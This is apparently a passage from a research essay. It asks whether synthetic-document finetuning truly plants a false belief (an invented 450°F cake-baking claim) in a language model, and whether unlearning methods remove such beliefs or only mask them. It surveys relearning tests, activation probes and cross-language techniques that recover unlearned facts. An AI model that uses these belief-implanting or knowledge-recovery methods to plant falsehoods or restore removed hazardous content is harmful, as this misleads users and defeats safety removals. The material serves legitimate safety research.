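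They deny that wellbeing requires consciousness. Suppose a being behaves just like a human but has no experiences. If it then gained a single unchanging experience of a white visual field, it seems odd that this would make its achievements good for it. A critic can reply that a blank field is the wrong kind of experience, and that the relevant experience is awareness of the achievement itself.

An implanted belief would support Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument about wellbeing as well as any other belief. If a developer typed "cakes bake at 450°F" into a language agent's memory, the sentence would be a belief on their account once it played the usual part in the agent's planning. But the argument needs a whole system of beliefs and desires, so no single belief about ovens affects whether a system has wellbeing. It is less clear that implanted desires would support the argument. Goldstein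 and Kirk-Giannini discuss a view on which a desire counts towards wellbeing only if it arises in the normal way, which would exclude an addict's craving and perhaps also a goal that developers had trained in.

They add a condition to rule out puppets. A marionette has no mental states, however lifelike its movements, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain it. When the cake model answers "450°F" to a direct question, its developers planned more or less that answer. They probably never thought about its estimate of a bakery's repair bills. An edit that produces only one reply therefore looks more like puppetry than an implanted fact that spreads into tasks the developers didn't foresee.

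A model's own opinion of its moral status is no guide, because a few thousand invented documents led Qwen3-32B to call itself a moral person. If a model does have wellbeing, though, a false belief may well reduce it. Some theories count knowledge among the things that make a life go well, and a model that wants to help people bake will fail if a false belief leads it to tell them to set the oven to 450°F. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that lowering an AI's wellbeing would be wrong unless it produced a benefit that outweighed the harm.

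Who is harmed again depends on who the believer is. If each conversation is a separate subject, pasting the 450°F claim into a running conversation misleads an existing subject. Training the claim into the weights before any conversation begins misleads nobody at the time, but every later conversation starts with the mistake.

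## What it would take for unlearning to remove a belief

If the developers of the cake model want to remove the 450°F figure, they can go back to the weights they had before the SDF. Developers have no such copy for something a model learned in pretraining, such as how to make a nerve agent, and training a new model without those texts would be far too expensive. Unlearning methods aim for a similar result more cheaply by adjusting the finished model. The cake model is a convenient test case for these methods because anyone who tries one on it can compare the result with the pre-SDF model, which it should resemble.

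### What each method rewards

Developers first collect a forget set of texts that contain the unwanted information and a retain set of texts whose content the model should keep. For the cake model, the forget set might be the synthetic documents, and the retain set might be a sample of ordinary web pages.

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Training normally moves the weights in whatever direction makes a text easier to predict, and gradient ascent moves them the opposite way for the forget set. Developers usually combine it with normal training on the retain set. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, write one step of the combined method as

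$$\theta' = \theta - \eta_r \nabla L_R(\theta) + \eta_f \nabla L_F(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights before the step and $\theta'$ for the weights after it. $L_R$ and $L_F$ are the losses on the retain and forget sets, $\nabla$ gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and $\eta_r$ and $\eta_f$ set the size of each move. The minus sign makes the retain texts easier to predict, and the plus sign makes the forget texts harder.

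The loss on a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, which is 0.1 when $p$ is 90%, 4.6 when it is 1% and 9.2 when it is 0.01%. The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can always raise it further. Suppose the original model, before it read any synthetic documents, gave "450" a probability of 1% in a sentence about cakes. Gradient ascent doesn't stop when the probability returns to 1%, because lowering it further still raises the loss. It also raises the loss on every other token in the forget texts, including "oven" and "the". Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, note that gradient ascent can wipe out neighbouring abilities along with the target and often leaves a model producing gibberish.

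Negative preference optimisation (NPO) was designed to be gentler.

 It comes from a common way of training chat assistants, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but it uses only the worse ones. With $x$ as a prompt and $y$ as the answer to forget, developers minimise the average over the forget set of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

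Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model now gives to the answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The ratio $r$ starts at 1, and the loss falls as $r$ falls. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\log \pi_\theta$ is $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. With $\beta = 1$, this is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely, and 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. Under gradient ascent it would stay at 1, which is why NPO does less damage.

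But NPO compares the model only with its own earlier confidence. If the cake model originally gave the 450°F answer a 90% probability, NPO's push to lower it has mostly faded by the time it reaches 0.9%, regardless of whether a model never trained on the 450°F claim would give it 5% or 0.001%. Shankar and colleagues describe another weakness, the squeezing effect. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so other answers gain whatever probability the forbidden answer loses. These may include paraphrases, such as "232°C" for "450°F".

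The third method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on activations instead of answers. Developers choose a random direction $u$, a list of numbers with length one, and a scale $c$. As Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, set it out, training then minimises $L_F + \alpha L_R$, where

$$L_F = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\sum_{t \in x} \|M_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2, \qquad L_R = \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\sum_{t \in x} \|M_\theta(t) - M_0(t)\|^2$$

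$M_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ in the model under training, $M_0(t)$ is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses. $F$ and $R$ are the forget and retain sets, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over their texts. The first loss pulls every activation on a text about 450°F ovens towards one meaningless point, which leaves little that the later layers can use. The second loss keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were.

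RMU's training objective comes closest to rewarding the absence of information. If its forget loss reached zero, every token of every forget text would produce the same activation, and a probe of those activations would find nothing about baking. But the loss covers only those texts, and it measures activations, not what the weights store. A request that doesn't resemble the forget set may still retrieve the information. The model must also be able to tell texts about 450°F cakes from texts about bread to scramble its activations only on the cake texts, whereas a model that had never read the synthetic documents would have no special reaction to the cake texts. RMU also doesn't always change the outputs much. On Atil and colleagues' combined score for forgetting dangerous knowledge and keeping general knowledge, RMU raised Mistral 7B from 0.28 to 0.40 but left Llama 3.1 8B at 0.29.

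All three methods measure a model's behaviour on a list of texts. But whether information is absent depends on how the model would respond to any prompt, and on what further training could recover from its weights. Developers can't directly minimise the distance from a model that never learned the fact unless they have such a model, in which case they wouldn't need unlearning.

### Four ways to stop saying 450°F

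If a test counts only answers of 450°F, at least four quite different models will pass it.

| Outcome | Asked for the temperature | Asked for a birthday cake recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to discuss oven temperatures | Leaves the temperature out, but may still set a smart oven to 450°F |
| Nonsense | Produces a string of unrelated words | Lists ingredients normally, then breaks down at the oven step |
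| Confident wrong answer | Gives 275°F | Uses 275°F, perhaps still with frozen butter |
| Real ignorance of the implanted claim | Gives 350°F | Writes an ordinary recipe with soft butter and a 350°F oven |

A refusal is weak evidence about what a model believes. In *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, Rowbottom (2007) imagines someone who skates warily on thin ice, shudders and pictures disasters, but never warns anyone else. He is probably a prankster who is sure the ice is thin and would enjoy seeing others fall through. Similarly, a model that won't state a temperature but writes 450°F into oven software probably still believes that 450°F is correct.

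A model that produces nonsense about a subject may still know the facts, just as someone who can't get a sentence out after a stroke may still know how hot the oven should be. If the model writes baking instructions fluently until it reaches the oven temperature, it must still be recognizing that subject somehow.

Wrong answers often come from cautious unlearning. Spracklen and colleagues describe a dilemma that Tan and colleagues identified: aggressive unlearning harms the model's other abilities, while cautious unlearning leaves the model fluently making up new answers to fill the gap. Tan and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to give a safe reply such as "I'm not sure". That may be the best behaviour for users, but the trained reply is a refusal, even though it sounds as if the model doesn't know the answer.

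The ignorant model in the last row gives the right answer because it learned about 350°F in pretraining and nothing has displaced that. It is ignorant of the invented world in which bakers use 450°F. The answer would be different for an implanted fact with no true counterpart. If asked about Dr Elena Marconi, the invented discoverer of the Fibonacci effect in trading, a model that never read about her should either say it doesn't know the name or make something up.

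Models make things up, so a model that lacks a fact can also give confident wrong answers. A single reply won't show whether the fact is missing or suppressed, but many replies might. Suppose developers had somehow kept every cake temperature out of a model's training. Its answers would have to draw on what it learned about bread and biscuits, so they would vary and occasionally include 450°F. If a model's answers include 440 and 460 but never 450, it still has some record of 450 that keeps the number out of its answers.

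### Three standards of removal

Shankar and colleagues distinguish three levels of unlearning, which can serve as standards of removal. The weakest, behavioural suppression, requires that the model stop producing the unwanted content under ordinary prompts. At the next level, the model's internal representations of that content must also be weaker, but need not be gone. The strictest, which they call true forgetting, requires the model to be equivalent to one trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. They find that none of the methods they review achieves it.

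They write the strictest standard as

$$U(D, D_f, A(D)) \approx A(D \setminus D_f)$$

where $D$ is all the training data, $D_f$ is the part to forget, $A$ is the training procedure and $U$ is the unlearning procedure. $D \setminus D_f$ means everything in $D$ except $D_f$. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the texts, so an exact version requires $U$ to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. A looser version allows some slack. For any set of models $\tau$,

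$$\Pr(U \in \tau) \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr(A(D \setminus D_f) \in \tau) + \delta$$

Let $\tau$ be the set of models that recommend 450°F. If retraining without the synthetic documents would produce such a model once in 1,000 runs, and the developers accept $\epsilon = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.001$, then unlearning may produce one at most about three times in 1,000. Both versions concern a set of documents, which suits an implanted fact well. It is much harder to identify which pretraining texts to leave out so that a model never learns that cakes bake at 350°F, because every cupcake recipe hints at it.

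Shankar and colleagues also treat the three levels as levels of security. Suppression stops people who can only send prompts and don't try very hard. Weakening the representations makes recovery harder for someone who knows how the model works and can do some retraining. Only true forgetting holds against someone with full access to the weights.

The standards roughly match the accounts of belief. On a dispositional account, belief depends on what the model would do, so changed outputs are the right kind of evidence, provided they change in every relevant situation and not only under ordinary prompts. A representational account needs the second standard, because it treats a belief as a stored item that may remain after it stops affecting behaviour. But the second standard is framed in terms of *weaker* representations, and representationalists usually think of a representation as either present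 or absent. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), Schwitzgebel complains that their models leave no room for a representation that is, say, 23% present. Representationalists could answer with Rowbottom's point that representations can at least be better or worse: an impressionist painting of the Houses of Parliament represents the building less accurately than a wooden model does.

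No account of belief requires the third standard. A baker who stops believing the 450°F figure still remembers it. She has lost the belief but kept the information, as people generally do when they are persuaded they were wrong. Likewise, a cake model that retained information about the 450°F recipes but treated them as a hoax would have lost the belief. That would be enough for cakes, but not for ricin, because the developers want to remove the instructions themselves.

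The accounts disagree about a model that never shows the 450°F figure in its behaviour but retains some trace of it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count stored representations as literally believed, so on their view the model still believes the claim if the trace represents it and is stored as a belief. A leftover pattern that only makes the figure easier to relearn wouldn't qualify. On Helton's evidence-based account, the trace is a belief only if the model is able to revise it in response to evidence. If no prompt can reach the trace, a report of burnt cakes can't reach it either, so it would seem not to be a belief. Flores's point about hidden capacities complicates this, because whatever hides the figure may also hide the ability to revise it. For a dispositionalist, the answer depends on whether the model has lost the old dispositions or something is only preventing them from showing.

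### A disposition that is lost or only masked

A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break if you drop the box. The foam only masks its fragility. Toughened glass isn't fragile, because heat treatment has changed the glass itself. A glassmaker could make it easier to break again by reheating it and letting it cool slowly, but we wouldn't call it fragile before then.

Dispositionalists need the idea of masking for people too. Schwitzgebel writes that at university he fully believed he knew the surname of Konstantin, who lived across the hall. Rowbottom objects that even then Schwitzgebel couldn't have recalled the name in some situations, such as when blind drunk, so by the dispositional standard he never had the full belief. The natural answer is that being drunk masks the disposition, which shows again once he is sober.

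The same idea suggests a rule for unlearned models. If a prompt, such as a question in another language or a request for oven software, brings back the 450°F recipes, the disposition was there all along and unlearning had masked it. If only a change to the weights brings them back, the disposition was gone, as with the toughened glass. By this rule, a dispositionalist should say that a model has lost the belief if no possible prompt can bring it out, whatever remains in the weights.

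I

 find this roughly right for models, but it faces a difficulty.

The rule depends on a sharp line between prompting, which leaves the weights alone, and training, which changes them. No such line exists for people, since even a hint that jogs someone's memory changes the brain slightly. Very little training may also be enough to bring the behavior back. If a few training steps on documents about pies, with no mention of cakes, restored every 450°F recipe, it would seem arbitrary to say that the model had lost the belief and then regained it.

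Research on the kind of preference training that NPO adapts gives some reason to suspect that NPO masks a belief instead of removing it. Atil and colleagues describe a study by Lee and colleagues of toxic language in a model after such training. The parts of the model that promote toxic text were still largely there, but small changes elsewhere had shifted its activations so that they bypassed those parts. Training can therefore change what a model says and leave the source of the old behaviour in place. The same may not hold for facts about cakes, since Atil and colleagues argue that models handle toxicity and factual knowledge by different mechanisms.

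### Still believing, or quick to believe again

Researchers have often brought unlearned facts back with brief retraining. Did the model believe them all along? The philosopher Robert Audi's (1994) distinction between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe helps answer this. A dispositional belief is one you already hold but aren't thinking about, such as your belief about where you went to school. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief you don't yet have.

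Schwitzgebel uses arithmetic to illustrate the difference between believing something and being disposed to believe it. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Once you know this, you can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because its digits add up to 4. But unless you often think about such things, you didn't believe this before you did the sum and were only disposed to believe it. He uses the example against representationalists who count anything a person can quickly derive from a stored representation as a belief, since that would credit people with a vast number of beliefs they don't seem to have.

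The evidence from retraining depends on which facts it covers. If developers retrain the model on the 450°F claim itself and the claim returns, that shows only that the model can learn it, as it did the first time. Relearning it much faster than the original model learned it would suggest that something remained. But people also relearn forgotten vocabulary faster than they learn new words, and we don't conclude that they knew the old words all along. A relearning test instead uses only other facts from the forget set. If the 450°F figure comes back after training on the facts about frozen butter and olive oil, the retraining texts didn't supply it.

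Even then, the model may have worked it out. Unlearning could remove the figure but leave the baking times, the safety manuals for hot kitchens and the advice on oven repairs, from which the model might infer that bakers use very hot ovens. It would then have had only a disposition to believe this, as with the sum about 112. A better test would use details that nobody could infer. If retraining on half of the Fibonacci documents brought back Dr Marconi's name, which appeared only in the other half, the model must have had the name stored.

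Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose using speed to distinguish stored beliefs from inferences, since people take longer to infer something than to recall it. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127. Schwitzgebel doubts that such differences would be detectable given the time it takes to process the words. Response times would be little help with a language model, which does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. But testers could check whether an unlearned fact returns in immediate answers or only after written reasoning.

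Even if a trace of a fact survives unlearning, that doesn't settle whether the model still believed the fact before retraining restored it. If the model didn't use the fact in any recipe, estimate or argument, whatever the prompt, it is better described as quick to regain the belief than as still holding it. A representationalist can disagree, but would need to show that the trace was stored as a belief and not just as information. The distinction hardly matters for dangerous knowledge, because instructions for making ricin that return after an hour of retraining are a risk either way.

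### A memory that fades

People lose beliefs by degrees as well. *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (Schwitzgebel 2023), a chapter in the 2026 book *The Nature of Belief*, treats such gradual change as a problem for representationalism. Ludwig summarises its main example in *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, a set of lecture slides on the chapter. A student believes that the Chinese philosopher Mengzi debated Gaozi in passage 6A1 of the book named after Mengzi. Over the decades, the memory fades in several ways at once. The name gets harder to recall, then the content of the debate and its place in the book, and fewer and fewer situations bring any of it back.

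On a dispositional account, it gradually becomes less accurate to say that the former student believes it, with no exact moment when the belief ends. A representationalist may say that the representation remains but is harder to retrieve. Schwitzgebel replies that unless people never lose representations, this one must disappear at some point, and asks when. If the former student sincerely says she doesn't know and usually can't recall the debate, he thinks it is implausible that she still believes it because some trace persists.

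Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answered an earlier version of this argument, the one about Konstantin's surname. They think the case seems puzzling only because the description leaves so much out, including whether the failure is one of storage or of access. Access also comes in degrees. Representations can vary in how many mental systems can use them, how much effort that takes, how many conditions they can be used in, and how much they influence behaviour. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise it in a list, so testing both recall and recognition would show which kind of failure it was. Moore and Botterill also deny that in-between cases favour dispositionalism.

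The same tests would work on the cake model after unlearning. If it failed to produce 450°F when asked an open question but chose it from a list of four temperatures more often than the original model does, that would be a failure of access. The model may lose information in a different order from the student, however. People tend to forget details first and keep the gist, whereas unlearning targets particular texts. A model could lose the sentence "bake at 450°F" first and keep its more distant consequences, such as a large budget for oven repairs.

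Rowbottom suggests a position between the two sides. Perhaps the memory of Konstantin's name remains fully present, but the belief goes the moment the memory becomes impossible to reach, and for that reason. This fits the silent model well, since its weights would hold the information without the model believing it. Developers could then remove the belief without removing what it was based on. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, goes further. He argues that if believing something requires a special relation to a mental representation of it, then people have no stored beliefs at all. On that view, even an ordinary model has no belief about cakes between conversations, and unlearning could at most stop one from forming.

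### Forgetting without a reason

A baker who burns several cakes at 450°F has a reason to stop believing that 450°F is the right temperature. Unlearning changes a model without giving it such a reason. Gradient ascent and NPO make certain sentences less likely, and RMU scrambles the activations those sentences produce, but none of these methods gives the model evidence that the sentences are false.

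On an evidence-based account, unlearning can still destroy a belief, even though it can't count as the model revising it. Helton requires believers to be able to revise their beliefs, which leaves open that a belief might end in some other way. If the baker loses all memory of the figure in an accident, she no longer believes it, though she hasn't been irrational or changed her mind.

A reasoner who gives up a claim because of evidence should also reconsider whatever supported it and whatever followed from it. In the earlier example, a baking manual raised a reasoner's probability for 450°F from 10% to 67%, and its probability that most bakery ovens wear out within ten years from 35% to 63%. Removing the manual's effect completely should return these figures to 10% and 35%. Gradient ascent might instead drive the first close to zero and leave the second at 63%. The model would then be more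 confident that 450°F is wrong than it ever had reason to be, but would still expect ovens to wear out early because of that temperature.

Overshooting could also spoil true beliefs. Many pizza recipes call for 450°F. A model that had never read the synthetic documents would still recommend that temperature for pizza, but one that had learned to avoid "450" near the word "oven" might not. The implanted belief could also return if the model still accepts the invented research on frozen butter and hot ovens. It could reason its way back to 450°F from those claims, just as someone who forgets a conclusion but remembers the evidence can reach it again.

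Developers could instead try to give the model a reason to change its belief, by training it on documents that explain where the 450°F figure came from and why it is wrong. If the model revised its belief rationally, it would remember the claim, reject it and adjust its related beliefs. But Slocum and colleagues found that models absorbed plausible claims even from texts that declared them false, so a model might learn to say 350°F without being influenced by the explanation.

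## Whether unlearned facts are still in the model

Researchers can test unlearning most directly on facts they implanted themselves, because they can compare the unlearned model with one that never saw those facts. For facts learned in pretraining, they usually have to use less direct tests.

### A model that never met the authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the now-standard version of this comparison in *TOFU*. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. In a trial run, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and words like "echoes" and "whispers" kept appearing in their book titles. A model could have guessed such details without learning them. For the final version, Maini and colleagues fixed attributes such as birthplace, birth year and genre in advance and took words for the titles from real books.

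They finetune one model on all 200 authors and then try to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. They finetune another copy of the original model only on the authors to be kept, so it has never met the rest. To compare the two models, they compute a truth ratio for each question $q$ about an unlearned author:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_j \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_j|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

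Here $\tilde{a}$ is a reworded version of the right answer, the $\hat{a}_j$ are five wrong answers, and $P$ is the probability that the model gives to each. The exponent, one divided by the answer's length in tokens, keeps long answers from scoring badly just because they are long. If the right answer gets 0.5 after this adjustment and the wrong ones average 0.1, the ratio is 0.2. A model that was never trained on facts about the author should usually have a ratio closer to 1. A model that has learned to avoid the right answer might have a ratio of 5, which is also a sign that it was trained on facts about the author.

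Maini and colleagues then compare the two models' ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares the share of each model's ratios that falls below a given value, and takes the largest difference across all values. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. They call this p-value forget quality, and a high value means that the test doesn't detect a difference between the two models' ratios.

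None of the four methods they tried in 2024 unlearned the authors effectively, but other researchers soon reported better results. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced NPO, counts any forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reached a forget quality of 0.99 when unlearning two authors, with almost no loss of other abilities. NPO, which came closest to that forget quality, lost an average of 17% on the measure of those abilities.

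A high p-value shows only that the test found no difference. With the 40 questions about two authors, the two models' shares can differ by about 30 percentage points before the p-value drops below 0.05. With the 400 questions about 20 authors, they can differ by about 10 points.

The method that scored 0.99 also shows that a match in outputs may reveal little about the weights. It trains an assistant model on the material to be forgotten, then subtracts the assistant's scores for each possible next token from the original model's. The original weights don't change, so they still contain everything the model knew about the two authors, and anyone who had them could leave out the subtraction.

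*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) applies the comparison to a series of unlearning requests. It measures forget quality on every unlearned author after the last request, so a method scores badly if unlearning the tenth author brings back facts about the first.

### Whether an implanted fact fades by itself

Training the cake model on other things might not remove the 450°F figure. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that models soon forgot mundane facts and randomly scrambled text during such training, but remembered facts that conflicted with common knowledge for tens of thousands of steps. Those facts also affected what the models made up in reply to logically unrelated prompts.

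This is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' finding that implausible facts are the hardest to implant, because Sun and colleagues measured memory rather than belief, and a startling claim can be easy to remember even if it is hard to believe. Sun and colleagues also erased most of the effects with a series of sparse updates, which change only some of the weights, and the models could still learn normally afterwards.

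Wang and colleagues tested whether facts implanted by SDF survive unrelated training. They finetuned the altered models on worked mathematics problems and found no drop in belief. They took this as a sign of real belief, because learning mathematics gives no reason to change a belief about cakes.

*Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, a small student project by Le-Cascarino, implanted false claims in a model with SDF, then tried to reverse them, and tracked how well the model distinguished true accounts from false ones. With only 34 eligible questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The project also measured only the model's choices, so even a complete reversal wouldn't show that the implanted claims had left the weights.

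### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning removes this fact, the final weights should be just as they would have been had the right answer been 1949, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

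$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ is the weights after it. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so at zero the weights give no clue to the answer.

Nobody can calculate whether a real model still contains an unlearned fact, so Deeb and Roger used a relearning test. They unlearned a set of facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, so the retraining couldn't simply teach the model the facts it was tested on.

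An invented example shows how to read the result. Suppose the synthetic documents also give the year in which each of 200 bakeries switched to frozen butter, and the cake model gets 95% of multiple-choice questions about these years right. The developers unlearn all 200 years, then retrain the model on 160 of them. It now scores 80% on the other 40. A control model that never read the documents gets the same retraining and scores 30% on the same 40 questions. The share of the knowledge that returned is

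$$\frac{80 - 30}{95 - 30} = \frac{50}{65} \approx 77\%$$

Without the control, the developers might divide 80 by 95 and report that 84% of the knowledge had returned. The same calculation would show a 32% recovery for the control, which never had that knowledge. Retraining can also improve the model's guesses. If most of the bakeries switched in the 1990s, for example, the control might reach 60%, and a score of 80% would then mean that only 57% of the knowledge had returned.

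Multiple-choice tests can be easy to game even without retraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on one well-known set of four-option biology questions.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, on facts that included the years of twentieth-century events. They compared three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with normal training on other text. For facts from pretraining, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of the original model's with every method. After RMU, retraining restored accuracy on the years of events even when the unlearning was strong enough to ruin the model's other abilities.

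The 88% is a ratio of accuracies that doesn't subtract correct guesses, but doing so would lower it only slightly. For example, if the original model scored 80% and guessing gives 25%, the corrected figure would be about 83%.

Deeb and Roger got different results with facts they had implanted by finetuning. They taught the model random birth years for invented people, then tried to remove them by unlearning. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but with the other two methods the ratio was below 35%. A model that had never learned the birth years reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so if the original model scored close to 100%, those two methods left very little for retraining to recover.

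Gradient ascent and training on wrong answers both succeeded here, which suggests that implanted facts may be easier to remove than pretrained ones. Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. The cake fact might be harder to remove than a birth year, because SDF spreads it over thousands of varied documents, but nobody seems to have run this test on the cake fact.

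Another experiment applied the test to a model that still held the information. The model learned the birth years while only the first half of its layers could change, then unlearned them while only the second half could change, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35% after unlearning, and retraining on other birth years raised it to 83%. With 31% as the control, the test recovered about 78% of the knowledge, although all of it was still in the model. The 77% in the bakery example is therefore best read as a minimum. A low score doesn't prove removal either, since an unlearning method might score low by hiding each fact in a different part of the model.

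### Why unrelated retraining brings facts back

If retraining a model on 160 bakeries restores what it knew about 40 others, something must connect the two groups. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that similar sentence form usually matters more than a shared topic, which researchers had assumed was the connection.

Yoon and colleagues began with an earlier benchmark in which retraining on closely related text restored the most unlearned knowledge. The related texts were also the larger sets, so the models had trained on them for more steps. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of steps and recorded the best result during training, most of the difference disappeared. For facts about Harry Potter, even the filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as text about Harry Potter did.

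They then ran a cleaner experiment with TOFU. After making the model unlearn ten authors, they retrained it on one of two sets of questions and tested whether it could again give those authors' full names. One set had questions about the same authors, such as where each was born, but none about their names. The other had questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the test questions.

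To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they used

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other, and $|s|$ is a sentence's length in characters. "Bake at 350" and "bake at 450" are 11 characters long and differ in one, so their similarity is 0.91. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the questions about the same authors had 0.23.

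With all three unlearning methods, retraining on questions about other authors' names restored more of the forgotten names than retraining on other details about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, a few steps of retraining on other authors' names brought the forgotten names back, while retraining on the forgotten authors' birthplaces and other details restored none of them. Yoon and colleagues counted only exact matches, and a model is very unlikely to guess a name such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so the name must still have been in the weights.

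Unlearning probably worked partly by training the model not to complete sentences of a certain form, so training on other sentences of that form reversed the effect for all of them at once. This explanation also fits Deeb and Roger's experiment, where the retraining and test questions were all multiple-choice. It suggests that Wang and colleagues' test with mathematics problems was rather mild, since few of those problems resemble a sentence about oven temperatures.

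Yoon and colleagues also propose rewording the texts in many different ways before unlearning them as a remedy. This made the facts much less likely to return, sped up unlearning, and did less damage to the model's other abilities. It isn't clear whether rewording removes more of the information or only blocks more ways of retrieving it. A relearning test that used many sentence forms would help settle that.

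### Looking for the fact in the activations

Relearning tests change the model, and each one takes a training run. Several groups have therefore looked for leftover knowledge in a model's activations. They also looked there because adversarial prompts can sometimes extract facts that seemed to be gone.

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) compare three models: the original, trained on all the TOFU authors; one trained without the authors to be forgotten; and the unlearned model. They give all three the same text, up to the point where the answer should come, then copy one layer's activations from the second model into the original. If that layer normally carries the answer, the original now gives the answer a lower probability. They repeat this with activations from the unlearned model, which should lower the probability just as much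 if unlearning removed the fact.

For each layer $l$, let $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ be the drop in log-probability with activations from the never-trained model, and $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ the drop with activations from the unlearned one. The score for one question is

$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}} \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}} / \Delta_l^{\text{ret}},\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}$$

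where "clip" keeps each ratio between 0 and 1, and the sums cover only layers with $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ above 0.05. Suppose two layers carry the answer. The drops are 2.0 and 1.0 with the never-trained model's activations, but 0.5 and 0.75 with the unlearned model's. The score is then $(0.5 + 0.75)/3 = 0.42$, so less than half of the fact has gone by this measure.

In models whose knowledge the researchers controlled, the score rose with the share of the forgotten authors that a model had never seen. Models that had never seen 10%, 50% and 100% of them scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00. Lee, Kim and Jo also compared the score with 19 other measures, using 150 models unlearned by eight methods. They rated each measure on how well it separated models that had learned the authors from models that hadn't, and on how stable it was when they compressed the models or briefly retrained them. The new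 score was best overall. TOFU's truth ratio separated the two groups well, at 0.947 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.234 for stability under retraining.

The score requires a model that never learned the facts, so it suits the facts in the cake model far better than facts from pretraining. It also detects only information that a question brings into the activations. Deeb and Roger note that probes find little in models unlearned with RMU, even though the information is still recoverable. RMU scrambles activations on the texts to be forgotten, so it might also score high without removing much information from the weights.

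Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, offer a test that doesn't need a comparison model that was never trained on the facts. They give a model a question about Harry Potter and a version of the same question with his identity removed, then subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference should mostly reflect what the model associates with Harry Potter. They do this for many questions and compare the differences, which should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

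In all ten models tested, the differences agreed much better for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors, whom none of the models had been trained on. But Harry Potter is also a far more famous name, so the test may partly detect familiarity with the name.

The results after unlearning were weaker. Across about 45 unlearned models, the facts were harder to recover by putting examples in the prompt when the differences were more scattered, but the rank correlation was −0.51, which leaves about three quarters of the variation in the ranks unexplained. For other ways of recovering the facts, different geometric measures worked best, and the relationship was sometimes reversed. The test may be useful as a first check, but scattered differences are poor evidence that a fact has been removed.

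Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found clearer signs of suppression by comparing layers across languages. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, taught models about its fictional authors in one language, then had the models unlearn two of them in the same language or another. A Qwen model taught in German scored 90 out of 100 on German questions about the authors. Unlearning in German lowered that score by 86 points, unlearning in English by 41, and unlearning in Chinese by 3.

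In multilingual models, the early and middle layers tend to represent meaning in a form that languages share, and later layers turn it into words. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning left the shared form largely intact and mostly changed the later layers. They calculated the typical shift in activations that unlearning had caused and reversed it while the model answered. This restored 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Google's Gemma, without retraining.

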